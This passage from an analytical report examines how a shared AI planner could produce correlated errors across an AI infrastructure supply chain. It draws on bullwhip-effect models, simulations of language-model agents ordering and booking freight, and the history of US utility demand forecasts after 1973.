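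The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation with a correlation of 0.59 between different planners' errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this correlation between different AI models on numerical estimates.

| Who shares a planner | Average output, independent errors | Chance of output below 80 | Average output, correlation 0.59 | Chance of output below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 firms | 92 | 16% | 92 | 16% |
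| The 20 firms in each stage | 77 | 58% | 83 | 38% |
| Nobody | 95 | 2 in 100,000 | 92 | 14% |
| The five firms in each chain | 98 | 4 in a million | 94 | 10% |

When their errors are correlated, a hundred different planners produce the same average output as one and reduce the chance of a severe shortage only from 16% to 14%. The small independent errors that remain still put the stages slightly out of proportion, which offsets most of the benefit of averaging. Separate chains are still the best choice, but by a much smaller margin.

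The true correlation might be lower. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.40 between the errors of models from different families on questions with right-or-wrong answers. At that correlation, separate chains would deliver about 95 on average and fall below 80 about 6% of the time.

A single planner for the whole industry would need a standard error of about 13%, instead of 20%, to match the average output of 100 independent planners. Even then, output would have a 6% chance of falling below 80, because nothing would offset the planner's larger mistakes.

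The planners have no constant bias, so each stage builds 100 units on average, and its average idle capacity is 100 units minus the industry's average output. With one planner for all stages, 8 units per stage are idle, all because the planner sometimes overestimates demand. With a separate planner for each stage, 23 units are idle, usually because some other stage is too small.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on free trade between firms. When all 100 firms have separate planners, the calculation assumes that a chip plant can buy from any equipment maker with a machine to spare. If each firm could deal with only one partner in every other stage, each group of five could produce only as much as its smallest member, and average output would drop from 95 to 77. The separate chains need less trade, because their stages already match, but their customers must be free to change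 chains. If every customer had to stay with one chain, average output would fall from 98 to 92, the same as with a single planner.

Real firms are somewhere in between. Machines for chip plants are hard to swap, and long contracts tie many companies together, but some contracts let a disappointed customer leave. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion agreement that the AI company Anthropic may be able to leave without liability if Nscale, a London start-up, delivers its computing capacity late.

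The example also assumes that a planner for several stages makes the same percentage error in each. Whether that is realistic depends on what the planner got wrong.

### Final demand

The assumption that one error reaches every stage fits best when the error is in the forecast of final demand. If a planner for the whole industry expects customers to want 120 units when they want 100, every stage builds capacity for 120. The stages match each other, but a sixth of the capacity in each goes unused.

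Data centre operators notice the error first, because they sell to the final customers. Equipment makers may have excellent years in the meantime, because chip plants are buying their machines to expand for the same non-existent demand. Those sales seem to confirm the forecast, and the equipment makers learn of the error only when the orders stop.

If the planner expects 80 units instead, every stage runs at full capacity, so expanding one would not raise output unless the others expanded too. Firms may mistake the resulting high prices and waiting lists for a temporary rush.

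A shortage at one stage can limit the surplus from an overly high forecast. Bryant reports that some experts regard today's bottlenecks as good for the AI boom because they keep computing capacity from exceeding demand. If the power companies can supply only 100 units, the data centres cannot run the 120 that the planner expected. The shortage protects the price of computing, but the other stages do not recover the money they have already spent on the extra 20 units.

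### A wrong technical figure

Suppose the planner is right about demand but overestimates the yield of a new type of chip plant, meaning the share of its chips that work. It assumes 80%, but the true figure is 60%. Plants with enough production lines to make 100 units at the expected yield then deliver only 75.

The problem appears at the chip plants as soon as production starts. A quarter of the data-centre capacity then goes unused, along with the power meant for it. The materials suppliers have no idle capacity, because a defective chip uses as much material as a good one. To deliver 100 units, the chip plants would need a third more production lines, but equipment and materials are short because their suppliers have not planned for the extra lines.

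In this case, using one planner for the whole industry does not keep the stages in proportion. All the chip plants share the error, but it affects the capacity of only one stage, so the result resembles the worst arrangement in the table. With twenty separate estimates of the yield, many of the errors would have cancelled.

Separate estimates are most useful for new technology. A company that has run similar plants for years can use its own production records to correct a planner's figure. Nobody has such records for a process that has never run at full scale, so every firm may accept the same guess.

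### A wrong lead time

Lead-time errors waste time rather than capacity. According to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, which lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level buildings can use. A data-centre building takes about two years. If a planner assumes transformers also take two years, a company will order them when it starts construction, and the finished building will stand without power for about 24 weeks.

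The power stage misses its date first, but the data-centre company bears most of the cost. It pays interest on a building that earns nothing, and any chips it has bought lose value as better ones appear. Bryant notes that Amazon usually buys servers and network equipment only a few months before a data centre opens, which limits the loss on chips.

If only one company uses the wrong figure, its customers can rent space elsewhere while they wait. If all 20 data-centre companies use it, their buildings may all stand idle in the same months. Total capacity is eventually correct, so comparing planned and final capacity would not reveal the error.

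Correcting the figure is hard because a lead time depends partly on how many others are ordering. Ordering transformers six months earlier would work for one company, but if every company does so on a shared planner's recommendation, the manufacturers receive all the orders at once, the queue grows, and the extra six months is no longer enough.

Some companies order equipment before they have a signed customer. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed an agreement to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Ordering early protects a buyer against delay, but it can leave the buyer with surplus equipment if the expected customer never signs.

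### A constraint that the planner leaves out

A planner may also leave something out. Suppose it checks that the country can generate enough electricity, but not whether the grid can carry it to the data centres. All five stages build 100 units, but the grid can connect only 70.

In *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but has difficulty getting it to them. A planner could also miss constraints such as local opposition, permits and a lack of skilled workers. Bryant cites an estimate by the market intelligence firm Currence that half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October.

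An omitted constraint can stay hidden until data centre operators apply for their connections, by which time firms at the other stages may have spent their money. In the example, 30 units then stand idle in all five stages, whereas the wrong yield left 25 units idle in only two. Every firm in the chain has built what the plan required, so the firms may take longer to agree on what went wrong.

A planner's good record offers little protection against this error. While the grid had plenty of spare capacity, a planner that ignored the grid's limit would have been just as accurate as one that included it. The difference appears only when the buildout is large enough to reach the limit, and by then many firms may have chosen the planner because of its record.

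Using separate planning models helps if at least a few of them include the grid constraint. Firms that use those models may reserve grid connections early or buy their own generators, and other firms can copy them. Bryant reports growing orders at Caterpillar and Bloom Energy for equipment that generates power on site. But if every available model omits the grid constraint, using many models leaves firms with the same gap in their plans.

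### How swings in orders grow along the chain

Besides the errors in capacity plans described so far, firms in a supply chain can create errors when they order goods from one another, even if final demand hardly changes. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass from the final buyer back up the chain. According to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after studying sales of Pampers nappies. Parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied considerably, and the orders reaching Procter & Gamble varied even more.

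Chen and colleagues describe five causes from earlier work by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang. Firms revise their forecasts after each new sale, wait for deliveries, order in batches, exaggerate their orders when they fear a shortage, and stock up when prices fall. The first two are enough to produce the effect and are the ones a shared planner influences most directly.

Suppose a data-centre company uses about 100 parts a month. It forecasts demand from the average of the past ten months. Deliveries take four months, so it aims to have four months' worth of parts in stock or on order. One month it uses 110 parts. The average rises by 1, so the target rises by 4. The company orders 114 parts, 110 to replace what it used and 4 to reach the new target. When the busy month drops out of the average ten months later, the target falls by 4 and the company orders only 96.

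In general, with a lead time of L periods and an average over p periods, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. If demand in one period is unrelated to demand in the next, the variances of the two parts add up. The variance of orders, divided by the variance of demand, is then

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

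Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, analysed how forecasting, lead times and information affect the growth in order variability along a supply chain. If demand is independent from one period to the next, and a firm forecasts it by averaging the last p periods and has a lead time of L periods, the variance of its orders is at least 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p² times the variance of demand. This is a lower bound because firms that also adjust their safety stock will order even more erratically. With L = 4 and p = 10, orders have at least 2.12 times the variance of demand.

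Now suppose four stages order this way: data centres, chip plants, equipment makers and materials suppliers. This example omits power because utilities cannot easily stockpile electricity. If each stage sees only the orders of the stage it supplies, it mistakes swings in those orders for real demand and amplifies them again. The factors multiply, so the last stage's orders have at least 2.12⁴, or about 20, times the variance of final demand.

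If every stage uses the final customers' demand for its forecasts, the lead times add up instead. Each stage passes on the order it received and adds only the change in its own target. The same formula gives the variance, with L replaced by the sum of the lead times up to that stage. For four stages the sum is 16, and the variance grows about ninefold.

| Stage that places the order | Variance without shared demand data | Variance with shared demand data |
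|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chip plants | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Equipment makers | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Materials suppliers | 20.2 | 9.3 |

In the busy month, each of the four stages adds 4 units to its target if they share data, so the final order is 126. Without shared data, each stage increases the deviation by 40%, from 10 to 14, then to 19.6 and so on, and the final order is about 138. A shared planner that gives every stage the same customer data removes the extra 12 units. The order is still 16 units above actual demand because the planner forecast lasting growth from a single busy month.

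Chen and colleagues emphasise that the effect persists even when all stages use the same data, forecasting method and ordering policy. It also does not shrink when many firms place orders at the same stage. Chen and colleagues show that the lower bound is the same for one retailer as for any number of retailers with the same averaging period and lead time.

Even the best possible forecast does not stop order variance from growing between stages. *On variance amplification in a three-echelon supply chain* models a chain in which each stage uses the forecast with the smallest expected squared error. The growth in order variance still depends on the accumulated lead time. The variance of each stage's stock equals the variance of its forecast error over the lead time, so any remaining forecast error becomes variation in stock.

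Forecasting from a 40-month average instead of a 10-month one reduces the amplification considerably. The variance then grows about 2.2-fold without shared data and 2.1-fold with it, so sharing makes almost no difference. A firm that kept a fixed target and never revised its forecast would not amplify swings at all. But if demand doubled permanently, the 40-month average would take more than three years to catch up, and the firm would run short in the meantime.

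The exact numbers depend on conventions and assumptions. Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* defines L as the lead time plus one period, so a lead time of 4 makes L equal to 5, and the factors for four stages become 39 without shared data and 13 with it. The formula also assumes that firms can return surplus goods at no cost, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption matters little. The growth is smaller if one month of high demand tends to follow another.

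The formula fits repeated orders for parts and materials better than orders for whole factories, which a company may place only once in several years, so applying it to capacity is an inference.

The ordering rule can matter as much as the forecast. *Characterization of the Bullwhip Effect in Linear, Time-Invariant Supply Chains* derives conditions that predict the bullwhip effect from how firms manage their stock, regardless of customer demand. Firms that get their ordering rule from a shared planner therefore also get the rule's tendency to amplify swings. Long and colleagues found that AI agents placing orders can add further swings, even when final demand is the same in every run.

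Sharing data is also different from centralising control of stock. *Centralized versus Decentralized Inventory Control in Supply Chains and the Bullwhip Effect* (Qu and Raff, 2017) models the bullwhip effect, in which swings in demand grow as they pass up a supply chain. In the model, the effect is more likely, and larger, when control of stock is centralised than when it is decentralised. If the same holds in a buildout, a shared planner that also controlled stock centrally could make the swings larger.

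Even accurate information can do harm if every stage acts on it. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) simulated a retailer, a wholesaler, an importer and a factory that all received the same warning that a port might close. In the first tests, the companies followed simple ordering rules without AI. When only the importer stocked up, by half of the expected shortage, the warning saved about 11% of the typhoon's expected cost. When all four companies stocked up by the full expected shortage, their response cost slightly more than the typhoon was expected to cost, because the retailer and wholesaler had drawn stock away from the importer, the only company that received its goods through the port.

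## Tests with AI agents running supply chains and freight

The companies in the typhoon tests above followed fixed ordering rules. Joo and colleagues also let language models place the orders, and other researchers have put them in charge of simulated breweries, drug factories and freight bookings. In most of these simulations, copies of one model run every firm, which makes them the closest experiments so far to a shared industrial planner.

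In tests where AI agents run supply chains and freight, a model can fail through random instability, ordering sensibly in one run and wildly in the next, or through a systematic error that it makes in every run. Random instability largely averages out across firms that share the model, but a systematic error does not. Repeating an identical simulation many times helps to tell the two apart.

### The Beer Game

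The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply beer. Each week, each player decides only how many cases to order from the next company up the chain or, for the factory, how many to produce. Deliveries take about two weeks. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. Only the retailer sees what consumers buy, which is four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

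Long and colleagues gave all four roles to copies of one language model and ran each version 30 times. In the best version, a small open Qwen model received the current customer demand and had a spending limit. Its cost over 20 weeks averaged 652, 80% less than the 3,207 average for student teams at Georgia Tech.

A few disastrous games raised the students' average cost, which makes the gap look larger than it usually was. Their eleven results ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, with a median of 1,735, and the researchers had already excluded one far worse game. The AI average was 62% below that median and within 7% of the best student team's result. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-4o mini, an older model, ran up more than twice the students' costs when it played without help.

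Identical games also ended with very different costs. In a 25-week version without help, the standard deviation of total cost was 26% of the average for the Qwen model, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 mini's worst game cost 8,644, more than twice its average of 3,927. Orders varied little from run to run at the retailer and most at the distributor and the factory, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this variation the agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought four cases every week, so it must have come from the agents' own decisions.

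Their mathematical model shows how small differences can grow. Suppose that each stage's target stock contains a random shock with variance σ². A shock changes the order once when it arrives and again when it disappears, so it adds 2σ² to the variance of that stage's orders. The next stage treats the change as real demand and multiplies its variance by some factor Γ, as in the bullwhip formula of the previous section, and then adds a shock of its own. At the fourth stage, the variance is at least

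2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³)

If Γ is 2, this comes to 30σ², fifteen times the retailer's 2σ². The model assumes shocks at different stages are independent, so it describes random instability but not mistakes the four copies share.

### Why repeated sampling did not help

A common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, but the runs still varied widely. Using the median answer worked no better.

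They conclude that the model lacks a sound method for managing stock. It overreacts to unfilled orders and overlooks goods already on their way, and its further answers repeat those mistakes.

This explains the high costs better than it explains the variation, because a model that always applied the same bad method would produce identical games. Some randomness must remain after the vote. The model may be almost evenly split between a small order and a large one, so that even a vote of 100 answers can go either way, and the supply chain then amplifies the difference.

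### Training and spending limits

Two other remedies worked. One was to train the model on simulated games, rewarding decisions that led to lower costs than the corresponding decisions in other games. A single model learned from all four stages, and then a separate copy ran each stage using only local information. The other was to cap each agent's spending at twice the total customer demand. The table shows the results for the Qwen model over 25 weeks.

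| Version | Average cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training on all four stages | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

These figures roughly illustrate the two kinds of failure. If twenty chains used the untrained model and their random errors were unrelated, the standard deviation of their combined cost would fall from 26% to about 6% of the average. But the average cost per chain would stay at 1,585, two-thirds higher than with the same model after training. All twenty chains would pay that excess, though some of it comes from the instability, since erratic orders are expensive.

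Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each of the four stages on that stage's own costs. These models performed worse than the untrained model. This is evidence for sharing a planner between stages, which depend on one another. The experiment couldn't test sharing between firms at the same stage, because the Beer Game has only one firm at each stage.

The spending cap worked partly because the researchers knew how much customers would buy. A firm in a buildout would have to base its cap on a forecast. If a shared planner overestimated demand by 20%, a cap based on its forecast would also be 20% too high, so it would not stop the firm from following the plan.

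### Reruns that contradict each other

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a similar chain of four companies. Each game lasted 12 periods, with customer demand of 9 to 15 units per period. Every model played each of three demand sequences twice, once in normal conditions and once with a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

The variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, depending on the model and whether there was a fire. At the supplier, the top of the chain, it was 13 to 179 times. A textbook ordering rule also amplified the variance, by about 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier, so the models were often worse than the rule but not always.

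Much of the amplification came from ordering in bursts. One retailer run by GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing, then 18 units three times in a row, then 12, then nothing for two periods, even though small orders cost nothing extra. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. The two companies' models seem to share this pattern, though GLM 5.3 Flash showed it much less.

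Amar then repeated some games with the same demand, prompts and settings. In one GPT-6 Luna game with a fire, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of demand in the first run and 134 times in the second. The fire made almost no difference to the factory's order variance in the first set of runs, although technical failures had affected some of the games without a fire. In the second set, it made that variance about six times as large. The software had also recorded failed calls to the models as orders of zero, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. With only three demand sequences, the experiment mainly measures random instability, and its comparisons between models are weak.

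### A bias that different models share

A systematic error is easier to see in how agents count goods they have ordered but not yet received. A case arriving next week should reduce today's order as much as a case already in the warehouse. Human players of the Beer Game tend to give incoming goods less weight and therefore order too much.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found the same bias in language models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. They ran the game 32 times in each setup and estimated how strongly each order responded to stock and to goods on the way. The models undercounted goods on the way in every setup, even though they all knew the range of customer demand and that it would not shift. Joo and colleagues found the bias in newer models too, but its size varied greatly between models. GPT-6.1 Terra counted 69% to 90% of the goods on the way,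 while Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted at most 27%. Switching vendors could therefore reduce a firm's error, but probably not reverse its direction.

Jiang and colleagues also tried mixing weaker and stronger models. Replacing the weaker model at one of the three upper stages with a stronger one made orders more variable, because the stronger model was reacting to distorted orders from the stages below. Using the stronger model at every stage made orders less variable. Showing all the agents one another's stock and unfilled orders reduced variability in every combination. Each chain used models from only one company, so the experiment does not show whether mixing vendors would help.

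### One warning to every stage

The typhoon experiment by Joo and colleagues tests more directly what happens when one imperfect signal reaches several stages. Four copies of a model ran the retailer, wholesaler, importer and factory for 40 days. On day 11, all four received a warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the import port. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Any closure lasted three days, starting on day 17. The researchers compared each chain's expected cost with and without the warnings, using the same ten sequences of customer demand.

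The first column of figures in the table below covers the cases where the update raised the risk. It compares the chain's extra orders with those of a chain in which only the importer stocked up, ordering just enough extra to cover the expected shortage.

| Model in all four companies | Extra orders, relative to that chain | Rise in expected cost due to the warnings | Demand sequences on which cost rose |
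|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 |

The increase is statistically clear only for the two Claude models. The expected cost of the typhoon to a well-run chain without warnings was 27.6, and Sonnet's reaction to the threat cost about six times that. The best fixed ordering rule saved 7.8.

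Most of the models also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer's stock, as in the tests with fixed rules. When the port closed after a raised warning, the importer's backlog was three times as large as without the warnings. On average, no chain gained from the warnings, even when the port closed. False alarms caused 44% to 90% of the losses.

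The warnings gave accurate probabilities, since the port closed in 70% of the cases with a 70% warning. The agents erred in how they responded, mostly in the same direction, as three of the four models overreacted and none clearly underreacted. A chain with a different model at each stage might therefore overreact as well, but Joo and colleagues did not test one. They also used only one prompt wording and a low reasoning setting.

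### Fifty shippers and one favourite

Ezaki and colleagues used a freight market to test what happens when competitors share a model. Each of fifty shippers had one load to send every day for 30 days and ranked its three preferred carriers out of twenty. If the first was full, the load went to the second, and if that was full too, to the third. Together, the carriers could handle 1.3 times the expected demand, so there was enough room if the shippers spread out. But even the largest carrier could take only about four average loads a day.

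On the first day, with one set of carriers, 34 to 38 of the 50 GPT agents acting as shippers chose the same company first (up to 76% of requests). With other sets, as few as 14 agents chose the most popular company. For a given set of carriers, the most popular company was the same whether the shippers used a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The favourite carrier in the most crowded case was cheap and had a good record, so it was a sensible choice for any single shipper. The agents judged the carrier correctly but failed to allow for others choosing it too. The first day therefore tested shared preferences rather than a shared forecasting error. The crowding appeared in every run, so these preferences were systematic.

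The crowding then eased. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum. Across the runs, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day and about 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. The correction left shippers worse off, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their average gain per unit of freight halved. When the researchers slowed the price changes to a fifth of their normal speed, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended with nearly the same share. Most of the easing happened because full carriers turned loads away, and prices mainly affected how quickly it happened.

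Ezaki and colleagues then tested four changes to the market:

- **Showing each carrier's remaining capacity for the day.** The share of the top three carriers at the end of the month fell from 46% to 29%, and the shippers' gain per unit of freight more than doubled, from 0.19 to 0.41. Carriers did not simply lose what shippers gained, because loads that would have gone undelivered now found a carrier.
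- **Dividing the shippers among three vendors' models.** The top three's share was 41% instead of 46%, a difference that could be due to chance in only five runs.
- **Keeping the list of carriers in a fixed order.** This had no clear effect.
- **Showing how popular each carrier was.** This had no clear effect either.

Capacity figures worked because they let each agent see what the others had already booked. Mixing vendors had little effect on the first day because all three vendors' models most often picked the same option. By the end of the month, however, markets in which every shipper used Claude were much less concentrated than those with only GPT or Gemini agents.

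All fifty agents used the same prompt and differed only in a stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. Real companies would write their own instructions and have their own contracts, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day crowding as an upper bound. A carrier's reliability also had no effect on whether loads arrived, so shippers lost nothing by trusting a bad rating.

A smaller experiment shows how crowding can cancel the benefit of a better model. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, with the less crowded side winning. Suppose the agents with a weaker model choose one side with probability 1/2 + ε, and those with a better model detect this and choose the other side with probability q. If f is the share of agents with the better model, their side becomes the crowded one once f(2q − 1) exceeds 2ε(1 − f).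 The two are equal at

f = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the better model stops giving an advantage when a quarter of the agents have it. In the experiment, the advantage of Gemini 3.1 Pro over a lighter version disappeared at a share of about 13%. When six of the 11 agents used it, those six did worse than the other five. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, the better model is worth less once competitors have it too.

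Chong and colleagues tried to keep the agents from crowding together by giving each one a private random number, but few choices followed the numbers and the advantage did not return. The study is a small pilot with one pair of models, and it gives only weak evidence that the better model was predicting the others' choices.

### Decisions about capacity

All the experiments so far concern orders or bookings. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a buildout by letting rival firms decide whether to add capacity. One language model plays the US drug regulator, a group of hospital buyers and two to ten drug makers. When a factory breaks down, the regulator can issue a public alert, and the other makers decide whether to add production lines, which are ready one quarter later. If they all expand, they may end up with more capacity than they can use.

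When the regulator warned early of possible shortages, the buyers' stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, but total supply hardly changed because the makers were unsure of future demand and held back from expanding. Average supply was also lower in markets with more competitors, though only five of the 40 cases had more than five makers. Cui and colleagues do not report how closely the makers' decisions matched, so their caution could be a shared error or a reasonable response to the risk of overcapacity.

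No experiment has tested the effect of a wrong long-range forecast on a buildout with lead times of several years. Deliveries in these simulations take days or weeks, and new drug capacity takes three months to add. Customer demand mostly varies around a constant level, and the largest lasting change is the jump from four cases to eight in the Beer Game. A buildout also has competing firms at several stages, which none of the experiments reproduce. The Beer Game, MANGO Arena and the typhoon study have several stages with one firm at each, while the freight market has fifty competing shippers but only one stage.

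The freight market test probably makes a shared model look safer than it would be in a buildout, because full carriers turned shippers away the same day and the shippers could choose another carrier the next morning. The Beer Game and MANGO Arena may overstate the danger from random instability, because each stage has only one firm, so no other firm's errors can offset its own.

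## How long a shared error lasts and whether a fast buildout would catch it

In the freight simulation, shippers that all chose the same carrier learned of the problem the same day, when the carrier turned loads away. Companies that all overestimate the demand for power plants may keep building for years before they discover the error. AI planners have not yet directed a buildout long enough to show how quickly their users would notice a shared error. The nearest evidence comes from two American buildouts, of power plants in the 1970s and fibre-optic networks around 2000, in which many companies had similar expectations.

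### Electricity forecasts after 1973

Utilities have to plan far ahead. A large gas power plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and the average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which utilities founded after the 1965 blackouts, publishes a ten-year outlook that draws on their forecasts. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from a US government laboratory, lists the growth rates the utilities expected. The table gives some of these rates and the total growth each implies over ten years.

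| Year of forecast | Expected growth per year | Implied growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 74% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 48% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 32% |
| 1986 | 2.2% | 24% |
| 1989 | 1.9% | 21% |
| 1992 | 2.0% | 22% |

Demand grew by about 3% a year in the 1980s. A utility that planned for 5.7% and got 3% would have had about 30% too much capacity after ten years.

The forecast fell eight years in a row, from 1978 to 1985. If a forecast reflects all the available evidence, the next revision should be about as likely to go up as down, because anyone who expects to lower it next year should lower it now. The chance of eight falls in a row would then be 1 in 256. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes the same pattern from 1974 onwards, with projections that proved too high and a growth rate that fell every year.

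The error therefore looks more like a bias than bad luck. Forecasters can correct a bias once they have seen it several times, but they were slow to correct this one. Growth in demand dropped in 1973 and averaged 2.6% a year until 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The ten-year forecasts did not come down to that rate until 1984, eleven years after the slowdown began.

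### Why the utilities erred together

The Office of Technology Assessment found that most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending past growth along a trend line, without accounting for the size of the economy or the price of electricity. Demand had grown by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972, so a trend line implied that it would double every ten years. This method worked while electricity kept getting cheaper, but from 1970 to 1982 its price rose by about 4% a year after inflation. Any utility that left price out of its forecast could not account for the effect of this increase on demand.

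National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the outlooks from 1974 to 1983, offers two possible explanations for how prices contributed to the error. Utilities may have expected the high prices to pass, or they may have underestimated how much customers would cut back. The economy also grew more slowly than they had expected. NREL also cites new appliance efficiency standards, factories generating their own power, and the utilities' own energy-saving programmes.

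The utilities had separate planning staffs and customers and did not share a model, but their similar methods and histories were enough to give them the same error. Forecasters outside the industry did little better. Craig and colleagues (2002) found that actual US energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of forecasts from the 1970s, with one exception, according to *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020).

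Incentives may have added to the error. A column republished by EnergyNow (2025) points out that utilities would rather have too much capacity than a blackout, and that new investment is one of the few reasons regulators let them raise prices. These incentives push every utility's forecast upwards, and better forecasting software would not remove them.

Because errors like these can seem easier to avoid in hindsight than they were at the time, Nelson and colleagues compared NERC's projections with those of simple models that used well-established techniques. The growth rates above allow a rough version of this test. In 1973, a forecaster who projected the average growth of the previous decade would have expected about 7% a year and made the same mistake as the utilities, because they used the same method. In 1982, this method would have given about 2.6%, and the utilities' forecast of 3.0%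 was closer to what happened. A simple benchmark would not have helped at the turning point unless it used other information, such as prices.

### What the utilities built and cancelled

Utilities were still completing plants they had started before they accepted that the slowdown would last. US generating capacity grew by almost 50% between 1973 and 1982. The reserve margin, the capacity beyond peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%.

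The surplus would have been larger if utilities had not cancelled so many projects. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 nuclear units, which accounted for 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). They had spent about $10 billion on these units, nearly 7% of their total spending on power-plant construction in that period.

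Bad demand forecasts explain only part of this loss. Utilities cited lower expected demand for about half of the cancellations, but they also cited trouble raising money for 44 units and changing regulations for 37. The cost of building a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold after adjusting for inflation. The Energy Information Administration cautions that the reasons utilities gave may not have been the real ones.

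Regulators mostly let utilities recover the cost of cancelled plants from customers and taxpayers. Investors bore less of the cost, so the companies had less reason to look for the error early.

In the Pacific Northwest, the investors did lose money. Electricity demand there had grown by 7% a year for two decades, and forecasters expected serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear plants and finished one. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds, which lost nearly 90% of their value almost at once. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced power.

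### Too low, then too high again

The utilities kept lowering their forecasts until they were too low. *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000) reports that by November 2000 NERC had admitted that its underestimate was substantial. Demand in the eastern grid had grown by about 3% a year over the previous decade, but NERC expected national growth of only 1.9% a year for the next ten years, partly because it thought unusual weather had pushed demand up. Power companies were more optimistic and had announced plans for more than 190,000 megawatts of new plants by 2004, while NERC expected demand to rise by only 60,500 megawatts.

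Demand then stayed nearly flat for almost two decades, so even the cautious forecast was too high. EnergyNow cites an estimate by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, that utilities and grid operators overestimated growth between 2005 and 2015 by 12 percentage points. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, overestimated peak summer demand 17 years in a row before 2024.

The error changed direction twice in fifty years, but each error lasted about a decade or longer. This limits how far firms can rely on the remedy for bias described in the first section, which is to lower a forecast that has repeatedly run high, because by 1990 applying the lesson of the 1970s had become a source of error.

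Data centres have now reopened the question. US electricity use has grown by more than 4% since late 2022, more than in the previous 15 years together. Some utilities say they will need two or three times as much electricity within a few years, but lawmakers and regulators ask whether these forecasts include data centres that nobody will build (Fortune, 2025). In *Fools Gold* (2025), the environmental group Sierra Club counted about 700 gigawatts of data-centre enquiries to utilities. The Texas company Oncor alone reported 156 gigawatts, about as much as all US coal plants can generate.

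Many of these enquiries are duplicates, because developers apply to several utilities and keep the offer that comes first or costs least. If each utility counts the application as real demand, all their forecasts are too high for the same reason. When AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 to 13 gigawatts.

In 2026 the Department of Energy issued an emergency order for a coal plant in Centralia, Washington, citing NERC's warning of shortages in the Northwest. *Third Declaration of Callahan Moriyasu* (2026) opposes the order on behalf of the state's attorney general. The declaration relies partly on a review by the consultancy Grid Strategies, which objects that NERC did not allow for duplicate applications, equipment shortages, or data centres that can reduce their use at peak times. It also compares two estimates of the capacity the region must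 add by 2030. The consultancy E3 estimated 5,641 megawatts, while the research group GridLab estimated 3,119, or between 0 and 1,218 if fewer data centres arrive or if those that do are flexible.

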